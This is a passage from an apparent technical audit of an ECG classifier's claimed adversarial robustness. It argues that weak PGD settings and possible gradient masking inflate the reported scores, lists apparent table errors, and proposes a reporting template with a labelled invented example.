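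MI-FGSM provides the strongest evidence. It left 106 fewer recordings correct than PGD at the same budget, so PGD missed a working perturbation on at least 106 of the 450. MI-FGSM's perturbations are also within the larger budgets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, where PGD left 378, 369 and 336 recordings correct. Unless the paper misprints MI-FGSM's accuracy or budget, worst-case accuracy is at most 61.3% at all of these budgets. Using 61.3% for the curve from 0.01 onwards lowers the summary score from 83.0% to 73.3%.

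This also removes the evidence that CASLCNet leads at 0.01. Ma's two regularised networks both kept 67.3% accuracy there under PGD, more than CASLCNet kept under MI-FGSM. Ma's networks may not be more robust, since MI-FGSM might lower their accuracy too.

Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, 60.9% of the CPSC2018 recordings and 86.3% of the MIT-BIH beats were still classified correctly. Chen and colleagues don't state a perturbation budget for this attack. If there was none, the attack should have caused nearly every signal to be misclassified, so either it failed or the results reflect an unstated limit.

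The budget curve also stops too early. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), a study of image classifiers, presents a fall to zero accuracy at large budgets as evidence against gradient masking. CASLCNet's curve ends at 74.7% accuracy. A budget of 1 could flatten every CPSC2018 recording to the same line, and the classifier would then give them all the same label. A working attack therefore has to reduce accuracy to 11.1% (50 of the 450 recordings) or less at some budget between 0.1 and 1. Running PGD over that range would show whether accuracy falls that far.

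### What may have gone wrong

The simplest possible explanation is PGD's step size. If the tests used Ma's default of 0.01, a single step at a budget of 0.01 moved a value from its original to the limit, while MI-FGSM's steps were ten times smaller. On MIT-BIH, where the budget was 0.1, steps of 0.01 would be only a tenth of the budget, and PGD beat MI-FGSM there, leaving 85.3% compared with 88.4%. FGSM's poor result on CPSC2018 is also consistent with this explanation, because its only step is just as large.

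The architecture could also weaken the attack. A distance unit's output depends only on the input with the largest difference, so the gradient for all the others is zero. After several such layers, each class score normally responds to just one of the 512 features. PGD pushes on that feature until another one determines the score, and the search direction may then change abruptly. Momentum combines the effects of several features, which might be why MI-FGSM did better. CAS adds another abrupt change, because the channel weights switch all at once when the auxiliary classifier changes its prediction, and the gradient doesn't reflect how close that switch is.

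An adaptive attack could deal with both by replacing the largest difference with a smooth average that favours large differences, and by pushing the auxiliary classifier toward a wrong label before attacking the final classifier. The attack also has to use the predicted label for CAS, as the network does in testing. Using the true label, as in training, would give the gradients of a slightly different network.

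MART's gain of 36 points under PGD doesn't rule out gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes image classifiers with an added front end that resisted PGD and the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, and attributes this resistance to masking. Adversarially training the classifier behind the front end could increase the resistance further. MART may have done the same in CASLCNet. Running MI-FGSM and a gradient-free attack on CASLCNet with and without MART would help settle the question, but the published MI-FGSM result covers only the version with MART.

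As another kind of evidence, Chen and colleagues report that attacked signals activate the channels of an ordinary ResNet18 much more strongly than unaltered signals do, while in CASLCNet the two produce similar activations. But that ResNet18 had no adversarial training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of CAS from that of MART. CASLCNet's activations could also be nearly unchanged because the attack failed to find harmful perturbations.

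### Apparent errors in the tables

Several printed values look like slips. Some are harmless, but others affect a conclusion.

| Printed | Problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH scores under SAP of 79.88 (Jacobian) and 88.63 (noise-to-signal) | These repeat the F1 scores under PGD. The original study gives 82.93 and 91.04. | CASLCNet's lead over noise-to-signal regularisation under SAP is 0.9 points, not 3.3. |
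| CPSC2018 F1 score of 70.12 for Jacobian regularisation under SAP | The original accuracies and F1 values point to 80.12. | The method looks ten points worse than it was. |
| ResNet18 with MART on MIT-BIH under PGD has an accuracy score of 68.81 and an F1 score of 83.39 | For the team's other networks on MIT-BIH, the two differ by about four points at most. | If the accuracy score is really about 83, adding CAS alone (82.95) brought no gain. |
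| MART in bold as the best method on MIT-BIH under SAP, with 91.90 | Ordinary adversarial training has 92.06. | MART is not the best method in every comparison, as the text claims. |
| Five units in the last layer of the CPSC2018 network | The dataset has nine classes. | Probably none, since the output size is given as nine. |

More seriously, Chen and colleagues write that they removed V3 to V6 because other leads determine them, but V3 to V6 are separate measurements. Ma removed leads 3 to 6, which in the standard order are the four computed limb leads. If the code did what the text describes, CASLCNet lost four chest leads and kept the redundant limb leads, and the attacks could break the relations between those limb leads. The code is probably right and the text wrong, but checking the code is the only way to confirm this.

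The team also seems to have chosen the strength of the CAS loss on the test set. They tried five strengths, and the scores for the best one are identical to the final test scores. Their training and test sets together contain every recording, which leaves none for validation. The five CPSC2018 scores under PGD range from 78.8 to 83.0, so choosing the best one probably raised the reported score by a few points at most. An accuracy of 85% on 450 recordings can vary by about three points in either direction by chance alone.

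### What the data support

The MIT-BIH results follow the expected pattern. Accuracy under PGD never rises as the budget grows, and it falls to 23.2% at 0.3. At 0.1, PGD lowers accuracy more than noise, FGSM, MI-FGSM or SAP. CASLCNet gets 85.3% right under PGD at that budget, compared with 72.4% for Ma's convolutional network with noise-to-signal regularisation. This is decent evidence of an improvement on single heartbeats, provided the two PGD attacks were about equally strong. It is not evidence that MART helps, because CASLCNet scores 91.02 with ordinary adversarial training and 91.03 with MART. Gradient masking also remains possible, since *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports image defences that generally pass the usual checks but may still mask gradients.

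On CPSC2018, the data support a clean accuracy of 84.9% and a worst-case accuracy of at most 61.3% at a budget of 0.01, but not the 83.01% as a measure of robustness or the 34-point lead. To support either of those last two claims, the team would need to run a stronger attack at every budget on CASLCNet and on the networks it is said to outperform.

### A short reporting template

Much of this audit was possible only because Chen and colleagues printed full curves for two attacks. What a reader can't recover from them is the share of recordings that survive every attack. On CPSC2018, MI-FGSM left 276 recordings correct and the Carlini-Wagner attack left 274. If they failed on the same recordings, 274 survive both. If their successes overlap as little as possible, only 100 do. Papers on images often give such a combined figure by running AutoAttack, as *ZeroGrad* (2021) does. An ECG paper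 can do the same with its own attacks by reporting:

1. **Data and classifier:** the version of the labels, the number of test recordings in each class, any copying of recordings, and the data used to choose settings.
2. **Attack settings:** the network that supplied the gradients, the loss, the number and size of steps, the starts, any limits or masks, and SAP's kernels in milliseconds.
3. **Accuracy curves:** accuracy under each attack at every budget, in the classifier's units and in microvolts, up to a budget where almost nothing survives.
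4. **Combined accuracy:** the share of recordings still correct under every attack, including one without gradients and one adapted to the defence. A recording that fails at a small budget also counts as wrong at every larger one.
5. **Any summary score:** its formula and its largest budget.

For an ordinary network with no added components, PGD with a well-chosen loss can serve as the adapted attack. The results for 200 recordings might then look like this invented example, where each entry is the number still correct:

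| Budget | PGD | SAP | Square Attack | Every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 176 | 176 | 176 | 176 |
| 5 µV | 150 | 158 | 166 | 147 |
| 10 µV | 120 | 131 | 150 | 112 |
| 20 µV | 60 | 74 | 120 | 52 |
| 40 µV | 9 | 18 | 70 | 6 |
| 80 µV | 0 | 2 | 24 | 0 |

The claim would be that the classifier gets 88% of recordings right without an attack and at most 56% in the worst case at 10 microvolts. PGD alone would have given 60%. PGD missed working perturbations on eight recordings, so the tester should try to improve it before publishing even the 56% figure.
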